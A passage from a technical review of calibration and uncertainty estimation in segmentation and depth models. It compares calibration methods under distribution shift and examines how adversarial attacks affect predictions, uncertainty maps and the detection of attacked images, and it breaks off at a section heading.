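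Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested global temperature scaling on five networks under each of seven shifts between training and test data, such as from synthetic to real streets or from earlier to later video frames. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 35 cases, but never by more than 12 per cent. For SegFormer, trained on synthetic streets and tested on Cityscapes, ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.264.

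More recent studies of other tasks also found that calibration applied after training helps little when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers under heavy cloud and found an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that corrupted inputs brought calibrated 3D object detectors back close to their uncalibrated state. Neither study covers per-pixel output, but the cause is the same, since a fixed correction can't adjust to new conditions.

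A temperature that depends on the image might do better, but the two main segmentation studies disagree on this. De Jorge and colleagues found local scaling clearly the best method on unfamiliar images, even when they fitted it on Cityscapes alone. On ACDC it sometimes beat a global temperature fitted on ACDC itself. In Wang and colleagues' results, local scaling raised ECE in 22 of the 35 cases. On the DAVIS video dataset, it raised SegFormer's ECE from 0.033 to 0.098.

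The amount of calibration data may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues fitted some of their calibrators on as few as 50 images, and note that local scaling needs more data than the simpler methods because it must learn image features. De Jorge and colleagues also tested a method that sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters, each with its own temperature. It helped little unless the calibration set contained images like the test images.

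### Recent comparisons for segmentation and depth

*VIDS-Seg* (2026) examines ultrasound scans of children's hearts from familiar and unfamiliar populations. On unfamiliar populations, common methods, including deep ensembles, remained overconfident even after calibration, and their uncertainty maps did not reflect the increase in errors. The paper's own method, which models the shift between populations during training, had the highest correlation between uncertainty and error on both populations. This result is directly relevant to finding wrong pixels, but it comes from the method's developers.

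Which method ranks higher can depend on the metric. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares ensembles with mixtures of experts, in which a gate weights the outputs of several subnetworks. On increasingly corrupted driving images from the A2D2 dataset, the mixtures had better PAvPU, but the ensembles often had lower ECE.

Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, changes the output layer so that the network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. A low total concentration signals an unfamiliar object. Hammam reports fewer overconfident errors and closer agreement between confidence and accuracy than in the baseline networks.

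There is less evidence for depth. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025), the comparison that favoured the Gaussian loss, tested it on Depth Anything V2 against a learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and sub-ensembles, which duplicate only some of the network's layers. The images came from indoor rooms, city streets, aerial surveys and a set of household objects. Only the household set has a deliberate shift, from synthetic training images to real test images.

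One shift particular to metric depth is a change of camera. If a new camera has a focal length 20 per cent longer than the one used in training, objects look larger, and a model that does not account for the lens places an object 12 metres away at 10 metres and one 24 metres away at 20 metres. If the predicted standard deviation is 5 per cent of the predicted distance, it is 0.5 metres for the first object and 1 metre for the second, while the errors are 2 and 4 metres. The standard deviations rank the two errors correctly, but each error is four times the predicted standard deviation, so a 90 per cent interval would contain neither true distance.

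### What an average over pixels hides

In a street scene of one million pixels, 950,000 might show road, sky and buildings, which the model labels with 0.99 confidence and gets right 99 per cent of the time. The other 50,000 show pedestrians and cyclists, which it labels with 0.90 confidence but gets right only half the time. Its confidence is 40 percentage points too high on pedestrians and cyclists, yet the ECE for the whole scene is only 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which looks excellent.

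Ding and colleagues measured a similar effect by scoring ten random patches of each CamVid image. After global scaling, ECE averaged 0.035 over whole images and 0.177 in each image's worst patch. Choosing the worst of ten exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since small patches vary by chance.

Removing background pixels distorts the ECE if they are identified from the reference labels. Wang and colleagues removed them this way for SpaceNet-7, a set of satellite images of buildings, and found ECEs between 0.61 and 0.77. They attribute the high values to the exclusion. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly on this test. Among pixels with a building probability of 0.3, it predicts background with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time. If only the true building pixels count, all its predictions there are wrong, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 70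 percentage points.

The same objection applies to one of their main findings, that wrong predictions contribute more to miscalibration than right ones, because they calculated ECE separately for each group. Accuracy among wrong pixels is zero, so their ECE is the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 everywhere would score 0.8 on its wrong pixels and 0.2 on its right ones. It is safer to divide pixels by something known when the model is used, such as the predicted class or the position in the image.

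Pooled ECE can also rise when calibration improves on every subset of the images. Suppose a model is 75 per cent confident everywhere, and right on 85 per cent of the pixels in one half of the images and 65 per cent in the other. The pooled ECE is zero because the gaps cancel. If separate temperatures then change the confidences to 90 and 70 per cent, the gap in each half shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the pooled ECE rises to 0.05 because the model is now overconfident on both halves. De Jorge and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and give it as the reason that using more clusters did not steadily improve calibration, even on the images used for fitting.

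### Millions of pixels, hundreds of images

Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so a million pixels provide fewer than a million independent tests. Ding and colleagues call it inappropriate to treat each pixel as a separate classification example, but they compute their own scores that way, as nearly everyone does.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If *m* pixels come from each image, and the correlation between the correctness of any two pixels in an image is ρ, then

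effective pixels per image = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 20,000 pixels are sampled from each of 500 images and the correlation between pixels in the same image is a modest 0.05, each image contributes about 20 effective pixels. The full sample of 10 million pixels is then equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. Using all two million pixels of a Cityscapes image would still give about 20, because the effective number per image cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. For a model that is 90 per cent accurate, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.01 if all 10 million pixels were treated as independent.

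De Jorge and colleagues found that ECE barely changed once they sampled more than 10,000 pixels per image, so sampling is a reasonable way to save computation. Extra pixels from the same image do not make the result more certain for new images, because they cannot show how much images differ.

Calibration error can vary a great deal between images. In Ding and colleagues' study, the ECE of the 233 CamVid test images after global scaling had a mean of 0.0345 and a standard deviation of 0.0352. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 0.0023, several times the 0.0005 difference between global and local scaling. The true standard error is probably larger, because the images come from driving videos, where successive frames resemble each other.

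### Edges and misread objects

Uncertainty and ordinary errors both gather at the edges of objects, so an uncertainty map can score well from the edges alone. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels has 1,200 edge pixels, half of them wrong, and the model also labels an entire 200-pixel pedestrian as road. All other pixels are right. A map that gives every edge pixel the same high value and every other pixel the same low one has a pixel AUROC of 0.84, about what Corbière and colleagues measured for real maps on CamVid. This map would flag 75 per cent of the wrong pixels but miss the whole pedestrian, which is the most important error.

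A study can test whether an uncertainty map finds misread objects only if its test images contain such objects. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides a driving benchmark with separate image sets for unfamiliar objects and for two levels of adverse conditions, so a good result on one set cannot offset a bad result on another.

De Jorge and colleagues ran a test of this kind on IDD, using objects such as auto-rickshaws and billboards. Cityscapes has no class for these objects, so the networks must mislabel every pixel of them. For most networks, the AUROC for separating these pixels from those of known classes by their uncertainty was roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This means that when a pixel from a known class was compared with one from an unknown object, the known pixel was the more uncertain in 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

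### When the reference is in doubt

Annotators also disagree at edges, so a model's measured calibration can depend on whose labels are used. Suppose one expert draws an organ as a square of 100 × 100 pixels and another draws it one pixel wider on every side, so they disagree on a rim of 404 pixels. The model's outline matches the first expert's, and it labels the rim as background with a confidence of 0.6. The model is right on the whole rim and 40 points underconfident if it is scored against the first expert's labels, but wrong on the whole rim and 60 points overconfident if it is scored against the second's. If both experts count equally, its accuracy on the rim is 50% and it is 10 points overconfident.

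The AUROC changes even more. It is undefined under the first expert's labels, because no pixels are wrong, and it is 1 under the second's if the rim is the most uncertain part of the image.

A single annotation mistake can determine the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin. Ding and colleagues point out that if a bin contains only one pixel, and the network labels it correctly with near-total confidence but the annotator labelled it wrongly, the gap is almost 100 percentage points.

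Datasets can also define classes differently. When Wang and colleagues tested networks trained on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, on COCO, they had to merge and split classes to make the labels match. The mIoU fell below 10 per cent, and ECE was about 0.4 or higher. Between BDD100K and Cityscapes, two driving datasets with the same classes, accuracy hardly changed and SegFormer's ECE rose only from 0.064 to 0.087. Some of the apparent miscalibration on COCO may therefore come from converting the labels.

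### Better accuracy, better score

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so a change in either one affects it. If a model has a confidence of 0.99 at every pixel and is right on 90 per cent of them, its ECE is 0.09. If further training makes it right on 95 per cent, its ECE falls to 0.04, although the uncertainty map has not changed and still has an AUROC of 0.5.

When Wang and colleagues averaged Segmenter's predictions over several image sizes, mIoU rose from 0.515 to 0.535 and ECE fell by about 9 per cent. Some of that fall may reflect the extra correct pixels. However, more accurate models are not always better calibrated. Larger versions of SegFormer had higher mIoU but also higher ECE, which means their confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

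### Why calibration still matters

These problems limit what ECE can show, but a user acting on the output needs accurate probabilities as well as a ranking. Suppose that failing to brake for an obstacle is nine times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.1. If a network assigns a probability of 0.04 to pixels that belong to obstacles 15 per cent of the time, the car drives on when it should brake. Even a perfect ranking would not prevent this, because pixels with a probability above 0.1 cannot be identified from their order alone.

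Better calibration can also come with a better ranking of errors. Local temperature scaling sharply improved how de Jorge and colleagues' networks ranked their errors on ACDC, even though the calibration images came only from Cityscapes. It made no significant difference to the ranking on the other datasets. The temperatures were higher on unfamiliar images and, within IDD scenes, visibly higher on some objects from unknown classes.

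Wang and colleagues' own method, selective scaling, uses a small classifier to predict from each pixel's class probabilities whether the pixel is misclassified. It then applies a high temperature only to the suspected errors. ECE fell in all 35 shifted cases, usually by much more than with global scaling. For the SegFormer trained on synthetic street scenes, it fell from 0.286 to 0.218.

Methods that respond to unfamiliar inputs also did better outside segmentation. In *Query2Uncertainty*, calibrators that accounted for how typical an input was of the training data consistently beat those that did not. *Beyond Accuracy* replaced the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty usually grows as inputs differ more from its training examples. The change roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, while accuracy stayed similar.

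### Fog does not search for weaknesses

De Jorge and colleagues deliberately tested only natural shifts and left out perturbations designed to cause failure, which affects how far their scores generalise. A benchmark averages over collected images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst image within a set limit on alterations. If an uncertainty map fails on one in every 10,000 permitted alterations of an image, testing random alterations will almost always make the map look reliable. An attacker with access to the model's gradients may find the failing alteration in a few dozen steps.

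Dividing every pixel's scores by the same temperature, *T*, offers little protection against an attack. To give a wrong class a confidence of 0.95 in a two-class model, an attacker needs a score gap of *T* × ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94*T*. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raises the required gap from 2.9 to 4.4. The attacker may then need a larger perturbation, but the uncertainty map contains no new information about which pixels are wrong.

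Local temperature scaling and selective scaling have the same weakness as ConfidNet and other learned error predictors. An adversarial attack also changes their inputs, so it can make a wrong pixel look like a correct one.

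## Attacks that target only the prediction

Most attacks on segmentation models are designed only to make as many pixels wrong as possible, and researchers judge them by accuracy or mIoU. The attacker doesn't try to hide the errors from an uncertainty map, so the map should mark them better here than under an attack that targets it. But an attack that pushes a pixel far past the point where its class changes can still leave its entropy low.

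### Detecting an attacked image

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used uncertainty to detect whether an image had been attacked. Their detector computes three values at each pixel: the entropy, one minus the largest class probability, and a margin that measures how close the second-largest probability is to the largest. It averages these values and the probability of each class over the image, which gives 22 numbers for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. A small classifier then uses these numbers to estimate how likely the image is to be clean.

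They compared several classifiers. The simplest uses only a threshold on the average entropy. Two outlier detectors are trained only on clean images. The last is a logistic regression trained on clean images and images altered by one attack, then tested on other attacks, because a defender can't know in advance which attack to expect.

The experiments covered four convolutional networks on Cityscapes (DeepLabv3+, HRNet, DDRNet and BiSeNet) and DeepLabv3+ on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Some attacks used the fast gradient sign method, in a single step or in 5 to 20 smaller ones, and changed each pixel value by at most 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They either made the correct class less likely or pushed every pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Another attack made the network output the segmentation of a different image. Another was designed to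 remove pedestrians from the predicted segmentation and leave the rest of it unchanged. A patch attack altered only a small rectangle of the image.

The table shows results for PASCAL VOC, where DeepLabv3+ gets 3 per cent of pixels wrong on clean images. Detection accuracy is the average of the share of clean images passed and the share of attacked images caught, so chance is 50 per cent. The last column uses a threshold at which 5 per cent of clean images raise a false alarm. In each pair of figures, the first is for average entropy and the second is for logistic regression.

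| Attack | Wrong pixels | Detection accuracy | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, any wrong class, ε = 4 | 18% | 66% / 69% | 19% / 27% |
| Single step, any wrong class, ε = 16 | 17% | 68% / 71% | 24% / 32% |
| Single step, least likely class, ε = 4 | 20% | 77% / 85% | 48% / 69% |
| Iterated, any wrong class, ε = 4 | 57% | 66% / 71% | 17% / 43% |
| Iterated, any wrong class, ε = 8 | 75% | 52% / 83% | 6% / 69% |
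| Iterated, any wrong class, ε = 16 | 81% | 63% / 89% | 13% / 74% |
| Iterated, least likely class, ε = 16 | 92% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| Segmentation of another image | 63% | 94% / 94% | 77% / 85% |

The paper's headline detection accuracy of up to 100 per cent comes from the attacks that are easiest to detect. These push every pixel towards its least likely class, which breaks the output into many implausible fragments with high uncertainty that almost any detector can pick up. The single-step attacks with no target class are much harder to detect, and logistic regression catches only about three in ten of them at the fixed false-alarm rate.

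The iterated attack with a budget of 8 makes three quarters of the pixels wrong, yet average entropy catches only 6 per cent of the attacked images while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of the clean ones, which is practically chance. Logistic regression does far better, probably because it also uses the class probabilities. These attacks tend to reduce the output to a few classes, and an image that is nearly all one class is unusual however confident the network is. The two outlier detectors had the same inputs but scored only 52 and 58 per cent, so training on attacked examples also helped logistic regression.

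The detection accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Maag and Fischer report the best of 40 thresholds for each attack, while a defender has to choose one beforehand. The fixed false-alarm rate avoids this problem, but 5 per cent is high for a camera that takes many images a second. At that rate, if an attacker altered one image in 1,000, a detector that caught every attack would raise about 50 false alarms for each attack.

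### More attacks and newer networks

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extends the earlier study. It used only Cityscapes but added two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, and a wider set of attacks. Average detection accuracy over all attacks and networks was 89 per cent, again with the best threshold chosen each time.

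Detection was again weak against iterated attacks that accept any wrong class. Maag and colleagues inspected these images and found that the network often predicted only a few classes, with low uncertainty across large connected areas. Detection was also less accurate on the transformers, which were often harder to attack. An attack that changes fewer pixels has less effect on an average over the whole image.

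Four attacks designed to make DeepLabv3+ output the segmentation of another street scene produced different patterns of uncertainty. Two of them, ALMA prox and DAG, reproduced the target well but left some areas highly uncertain, and the detectors caught them more easily. The other two, one of which was projected gradient descent, produced large areas of confident output with only small uncertain patches.

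The study trained the logistic regression on a very weak single-step attack with a budget of 2, on the theory that learning from faint traces would help it detect subtle attacks. It clearly beat the other detectors on the transformers. But on DDRNet the detectors trained only on clean images did better, so what it had learned from one attack did not carry over to the others.

Both studies make the strong assumption that the detector stays private, though the attacker may know everything about the segmentation network. Every number the detector uses is an average of the network's output, so an attacker who obtained the detector could compute gradients through it as easily as through the network. An attacker who knew only the general method could try to keep the average entropy near its usual level. The iterated attack with a budget of 8 defeated the entropy threshold on PASCAL VOC, although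 it was not designed to.

### Detecting the image is not finding the pixels

Recognising an attacked image doesn't show that uncertainty is high at its wrong pixels. The simplest reason is that averages contain no information about position. Shuffling the network's outputs among the pixels of an image would move the uncertain pixels to random places, but all 22 numbers, and therefore the detector's result, would stay the same.

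A detector can even catch an attack because the uncertainty map fails to mark the wrong pixels. In an invented example, an image has 10,000 pixels. On the clean version, 9,500 right pixels have an entropy of 0.1 and 500 wrong ones have 0.8, so the average is 0.135. After an attack, 8,000 wrong pixels have an entropy of 0.02 and the 2,000 that are still right have 0.3, so the average falls to 0.076. A detector that has learned the usual range of averages could flag the image because its average is unusually low. But every wrong pixel has lower entropy than every right one, so the pixel AUROC is zero.

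Real attacks have a similar effect. In Maag and Fischer's example heatmaps, iterated attacks that accept any wrong class left entropy low (dark) everywhere except along the borders between segments. They explain that these attacks can be detected because they lower the average uncertainty below that of the clean image. Since this kind of attack makes most pixels wrong, most of the errors must lie in the dark areas.

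The heatmaps were more informative under single-step attacks. They still showed recognisable shapes from the scene, and uncertainty was high in places where the attack had succeeded. On PASCAL VOC, logistic regression was least accurate at recognising single-step attacks that accept any wrong class, so an attack may be hard to recognise from the image averages even when the heatmap locates many of its errors. The heatmaps cover only a few example images, so this is tentative.

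Detection accuracy for the pedestrian-removal attack on Cityscapes reached 97 per cent in the first study. But if pedestrians cover 1 per cent of an image, raising the uncertainty at all their pixels from 0 to the maximum of 1 would raise the image's average by only 0.01. The detector may instead be responding to side effects of the perturbation elsewhere in the image, or to the missing pedestrian probability. In either case, it would alert a driver-assistance system to a problem without showing where the missing people are.

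The extended study also tested a small neural network that took the whole entropy heatmap as input instead of the averages. This network could in principle use the location of the uncertain pixels, and it was often among the best detectors. But it still classified each image as a whole, and it was trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, whether or not the uncertain pixels were predicted wrongly. Neither study reports a pixel AUROC or the share of wrong pixels that the uncertainty map flags under attack.

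### Which pixels change first

Attack designers have found another use for uncertainty, as a guide to the pixels that are easiest to change. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, start from the distance between an input and the boundary where the predicted class changes. For a linear model, the distance for one pixel is

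distance = (*p*(predicted class) − *p*(other class)) / size of the gradient of that difference.

A pixel's distance from the decision boundary is roughly its margin, the gap between its top two class probabilities, divided by the size of that margin's gradient with respect to the image. A pixel with nearly equal class probabilities has a small margin, so a small change to the image is likely to flip it. But a pixel with a margin of 0.9 and a gradient of 9 is just as close to the boundary as one with a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.5. A pixel with low uncertainty on a clean image can therefore still be easy to attack.

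The first method multiplies each pixel's loss by e raised to the power of the pixel's entropy, so the attack concentrates on uncertain pixels. With three classes, a pixel with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets about 2.9. This weighting made single-step and iterated attacks more damaging, which supports the idea that uncertain pixels flip more easily. However, a second method that did not weight pixels by entropy worked even better.

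Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, tested the idea more directly. They attacked only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1, then only those with lower confidence. Attacking the fully confident pixels had almost no effect. This may be partly because the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes when the correct class has a probability of 1, which gives the attack little to follow. A small perturbation might still be able to change the predictions for those pixels.

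EroSeg, the attack by Song and colleagues, begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this limit at every step, to 0.91, 0.96, 0.98 and so on. They reason that segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so changing the low-confidence pixels, typically at object boundaries or in complex textures, removes support for their more confident neighbours. On PASCAL VOC, ten steps brought the mIoU of two ordinary networks below 3 per cent. Song and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to errors spreading from uncertain to confident pixels, but they measured only mIoU and did not track this spread pixel by pixel.

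If the explanation is right, an uncertainty map of the clean image shows fairly well where a weak attack will cause errors. But the user sees a map of the attacked image, and a strong attack also changes predictions at pixels that had low uncertainty in the clean image.

### How confident the wrong pixels become

The second method in Maag and Fischer's attack paper sets the loss to zero at any pixel where the model already gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75 per cent, so that the attack focuses on the remaining pixels. They chose a high threshold because a pixel that has only just flipped could return to the correct class as the attack targets others.

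This rule has an effect only if the attack produces confidently wrong pixels as it runs, and the effect was large. For projected gradient descent, the rule raised the share of wrong pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points. On PASCAL VOC, with the PSPNet network and a budget of about 1/255, it made 99.7 per cent of pixels wrong, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier scheme that favoured pixels with weak robustness guarantees. These gains suggest that ordinary attacks push many pixels well past the point where the class changes, but Maag and Fischer do not count these pixels.

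*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the cross-entropy gradient at a pixel grows as the probability *p* of its correct class falls. With two classes, the gradient on the class scores is proportional to 1 − *p*. A correctly classified pixel with *p* = 0.9 contributes 0.1, while a misclassified pixel with *p* = 0.02 contributes 0.98. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore acts mostly on pixels that are already wrong, making the model more confident in its wrong predictions there.

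TsallisPGD replaces cross-entropy with a loss that has an adjustable parameter, *q*:

Tsallis loss = (1 − *p*^(1−*q*)) / (1 − *q*).

This multiplies each pixel's gradient by *p*^(1−*q*). At *q* = 0, the right pixel in the example contributes 0.09 and the wrong one about 0.02, so the right pixel has more than four times the influence. The influence is greatest at *p* = (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*), which is 0.75 for *q* = −2 and 0.5 for *q* = 0. As *q* approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. TsallisPGD raises *q* from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it focuses on confident right pixels first.

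The attack's loss function considerably affects accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a network trained to resist attacks classified 52 per cent of pixels correctly under a cross-entropy attack with a budget of 12/255, but only 32 per cent under the most effective single value of *q*. Combining several values lowered accuracy to 27 per cent. Matyasko and colleagues infer that different values expose different vulnerable pixels. The same gain could also arise if different values work better on different images.

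They report accuracy and mIoU but don't measure uncertainty, which the gradients should also affect. With two classes and entropy scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel whose wrong class has a probability of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 and stands out in an uncertainty map. If the attack raises that probability to 0.98, the entropy falls to 0.14. An attack using plain cross-entropy keeps pushing the probability up, while one that ignores confidently wrong pixels stops pushing them. The attack that makes the most pixels wrong may therefore leave more of them visible in the map than a weaker attack does.

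This prediction comes from the loss functions, and none of these studies tested it. TsallisPGD's final steps return to cross-entropy, which might hide the errors again. Still, the prediction implies that a test of an uncertainty map should not rely on whichever attack reduces accuracy the most.

### Choosing a test that leaves something to measure

At the usual budget of 8/255, strong attacks can make the prediction wrong at every pixel. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most successful result. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell to zero on both Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. Pixel AUROC is undefined in that case because it requires both right and wrong pixels. Rejecting the whole image catches every wrong pixel with no false alarms, so finding the wrong pixels is no longer a separate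 problem from detecting attacked images.

Studies should test pixel-level uncertainty on attacks that make the prediction wrong in only part of an image, because that is where it is useful. One way to create such cases is to use a smaller attack budget, but it may have to be very small, since even 0.25/255 was enough for TsallisPGD to reduce an ordinary PSPNet's accuracy on Cityscapes to 7 per cent. Another way is to attack a more robust network. One PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained entirely on altered images still classified 51 per cent of Cityscapes pixels correctly after all ten attacks, which leaves plenty of right and wrong pixels to compare.

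The results for the ten attacks also show that testing with one is not enough, because none was the most effective against every network. Halmosi and colleagues found that several networks previously reported as robust had almost no accuracy left under the full set. For each image, their evaluation selects the attack that reduces accuracy or mIoU the most. An equivalent test of an uncertainty map would select the attack under which the map flags the smallest share of the newly wrong pixels. That could be a different attack, because an attack that does more damage to the prediction does not necessarily do more damage to the map.

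Small objects need a separate check. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects were often easier to attack, even when the model still segmented large objects well, and that pixel accuracy and the usual class-averaged mIoU were relatively insensitive to these failures. They recommend also calculating mIoU for each image and averaging the results. Pixel AUROC is also relatively insensitive to failures on small objects.

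### Depth errors and average uncertainty

In depth estimation too, a rise in average uncertainty under attack does not show that the uncertainty map finds the errors. If average error and average uncertainty both rise as the attack gets stronger, the model reacts to the attack in some way, but the two may rise at different pixels. This applies to evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues tested on adversarially altered images, and to any other method that outputs a distance and an uncertainty.

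Suppose that error and uncertainty are both 0.1 metres at every pixel of an image. An attack then raises only the error in the left half and only the uncertainty in the right half, each to 2 metres. Average error and average uncertainty both rise to 1.05 metres, even though the uncertainty map marks the wrong half and its pixel AUROC is zero. Detecting this requires comparing uncertainty with error across pixels within the image, for example with a Spearman correlation.

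In depth models, it is also harder to tell which attacks ignore the uncertainty. An attack that maximises only the depth error ignores it, although the uncertainty may still change because both outputs share most of the network. If the model was trained with the Gaussian loss, an attack that maximises the training loss targets the uncertainty as well as the depth. At a pixel with an error of 2 metres and a σ of 0.2 metres, doubling the error raises the loss from about 48 to about 198, and so does halving σ. Wherever the error is larger than σ, the attack can raise the loss by making the model more confident, even if the attacker never intended to change the uncertainty map.

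## Attacks that target the uncertainty map

An attacker who knows that someone relies on the uncertainty map can attack the map itself. Uncertainty values have no reference labels, so it is not obvious what makes one wrong. Ledda and colleagues (2023) judge the map by its purpose, which is to show higher uncertainty where a mistake is more likely. An attack on the map succeeds if it breaks that relationship, whether or not any prediction changes.

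The overconfidence and underconfidence attacks that they distinguish can be written as objectives. If *U* is the uncertainty and δ is a perturbation within the budget, then

overconfidence attack: choose δ to make *U*(image + δ) as low as possible;

underconfidence attack: choose δ to make *U*(image + δ) as high as possible.

An overconfidence attack might lead police to trust a crowd-counting system that undercounts in bad weather, while an underconfidence attack might make a doctor recheck every part of a tumour outline. Ledda and colleagues ran only the overconfidence attack.

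Either attack can make a map useless without changing any pixel's predicted class. In the earlier example of a clean 10,000-pixel image, the map flags 400 of the 500 wrong pixels. An overconfidence attack that pushes every uncertainty value below the threshold cuts that number to zero. If an underconfidence attack pushes every value above the threshold, the map flags all 9,500 right pixels along with the 500 wrong ones. Neither attack has to change how the pixels rank by uncertainty, so the pixel AUROC may stay the same. To reverse the ranking, an attacker has to know which pixels are wrong and treat them differently from the right ones.

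### Two images from PASCAL VOC

In the 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues tested segmentation on PASCAL VOC with a fully convolutional network, an early segmentation design. They added dropout after training and allowed an attack budget of 2/255. On clean images, the network segmented objects poorly, but its uncertainty was correctly high along object edges and where it had missed an object. They then tried three attacks.

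| Aim of the attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Make the dropout runs agree | Variance falls overall, but less along edges |
| Push every pixel towards the most common class | Variance and entropy fall at every pixel |
| Push pixels towards a wrong class | A large region becomes wrong, but uncertainty falls less |

Ledda and colleagues suggest that edges stay uncertain because the prediction has to change abruptly there. If a dog remains in the prediction, the most likely class must switch from dog to background at its outline. Pushing every pixel towards the background removes both the dog and its uncertain outline.

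This second attack is the most worrying for anyone who wants to find wrong pixels. If it succeeded completely on a 10,000-pixel image with a 2,000-pixel dog, the model would label the whole image as background. The 2,000 dog pixels would be wrong but have about the same low uncertainty as the 8,000 correct ones, so the pixel AUROC would be close to 0.5. The attacker wouldn't need reference labels, because they could identify the most common class from the network's own prediction.

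The first attack could also do more harm than it appears to, because a map that marks only edges would no longer show where the network missed an object. Such a map can still have a good AUROC.

The third result may depend on the small budget, which may leave many pixels just past the point where the predicted class changes. Maag and Fischer found that, with larger budgets, an attack aimed only at the prediction can push average uncertainty below its level on the clean image.

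All this evidence comes from one figure with two example images. It shows that an overconfidence attack can work on a segmentation model, but not how often it works or how it affects the pixel AUROC over a test set.

### Ensembles and dropout

The same paper's classification experiments are more extensive. On CIFAR-10, the most effective attack pushed each image further towards the class the model already favoured, which reduced variance and entropy but left accuracy unchanged. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the variance of a five-member ensemble fell to about 10⁻⁶ and that of dropout-trained networks to about 10⁻⁴. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.001 and 0.01 in the class probabilities, so even with dropout, the more resistant method, the predictions disagreed very little.

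Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had not learned, and attacked the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mostly unfamiliar ones. As the attack budget grew, this procedure began to remove the familiar images first. Dropout was again the most robust method.

They call the ensemble's weakness surprising because ensembles are widely regarded as accurate. One likely reason for the weakness is that an ensemble is a fixed set of networks, so an attacker with access to all five can search for a perturbation that works on the same networks the user will run. Dropout draws new random versions of the network each time, so the perturbation must also work on versions the attacker never sampled.

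Another reason is that networks can agree without becoming similar. If two networks give the class "road" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60, the variance is 0.036. If an attack raises both probabilities above 0.999, they differ by less than 0.001 and the variance is almost zero. The attacker only has to make each network very confident in the same class, which is easier if the networks share an architecture and training data.

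In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) describe an attack that lowers a model's confidence in right predictions and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted class. They tested it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that larger ensembles were harder to attack. The table gives the AURC for ResNet-50 networks when the attacker has full access. The last column is the model's error rate, which equals the AURC of a ranking unrelated to the errors.

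| Model | Clean | Budget 0.13/255 | Budget 1.3/255 | Unrelated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.228 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 | 0.224 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.222 |

At the smaller budget, the single network's confidence already ranks images worse than random, while all three ensembles still do better than random. At the larger budget, which is still tiny, every ranking is almost fully reversed. A fully reversed ranking, which puts every image the model gets wrong ahead of every image it gets right, has an AURC of *e*(1 − ln *e*), where *e* is the error rate. For the single network, this is 0.58.

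The two studies may be compatible. Ledda and colleagues compared an ensemble with dropout and measured how far the variance fell, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles of different sizes and measured the ranking. Ledda and colleagues also expect a larger ensemble to be more robust. But in Galil and El-Yaniv's results, the advantage of size shrinks quickly as the budget grows, so adding networks seems to delay the failure more than prevent it.

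Reversing the uncertainty ranking of pixels within an image would probably be harder than reversing the ranking of whole images. Galil and El-Yaniv could perturb each image separately and needed only one true label per image. In segmentation, the attacker would need to know which pixels the model gets wrong, and a single perturbation would have to make the model more certain about some pixels and less certain about their neighbours. Lowering uncertainty across the whole image requires neither this knowledge nor opposite changes in neighbouring pixels.

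### Why a map can be attacked through its gradient

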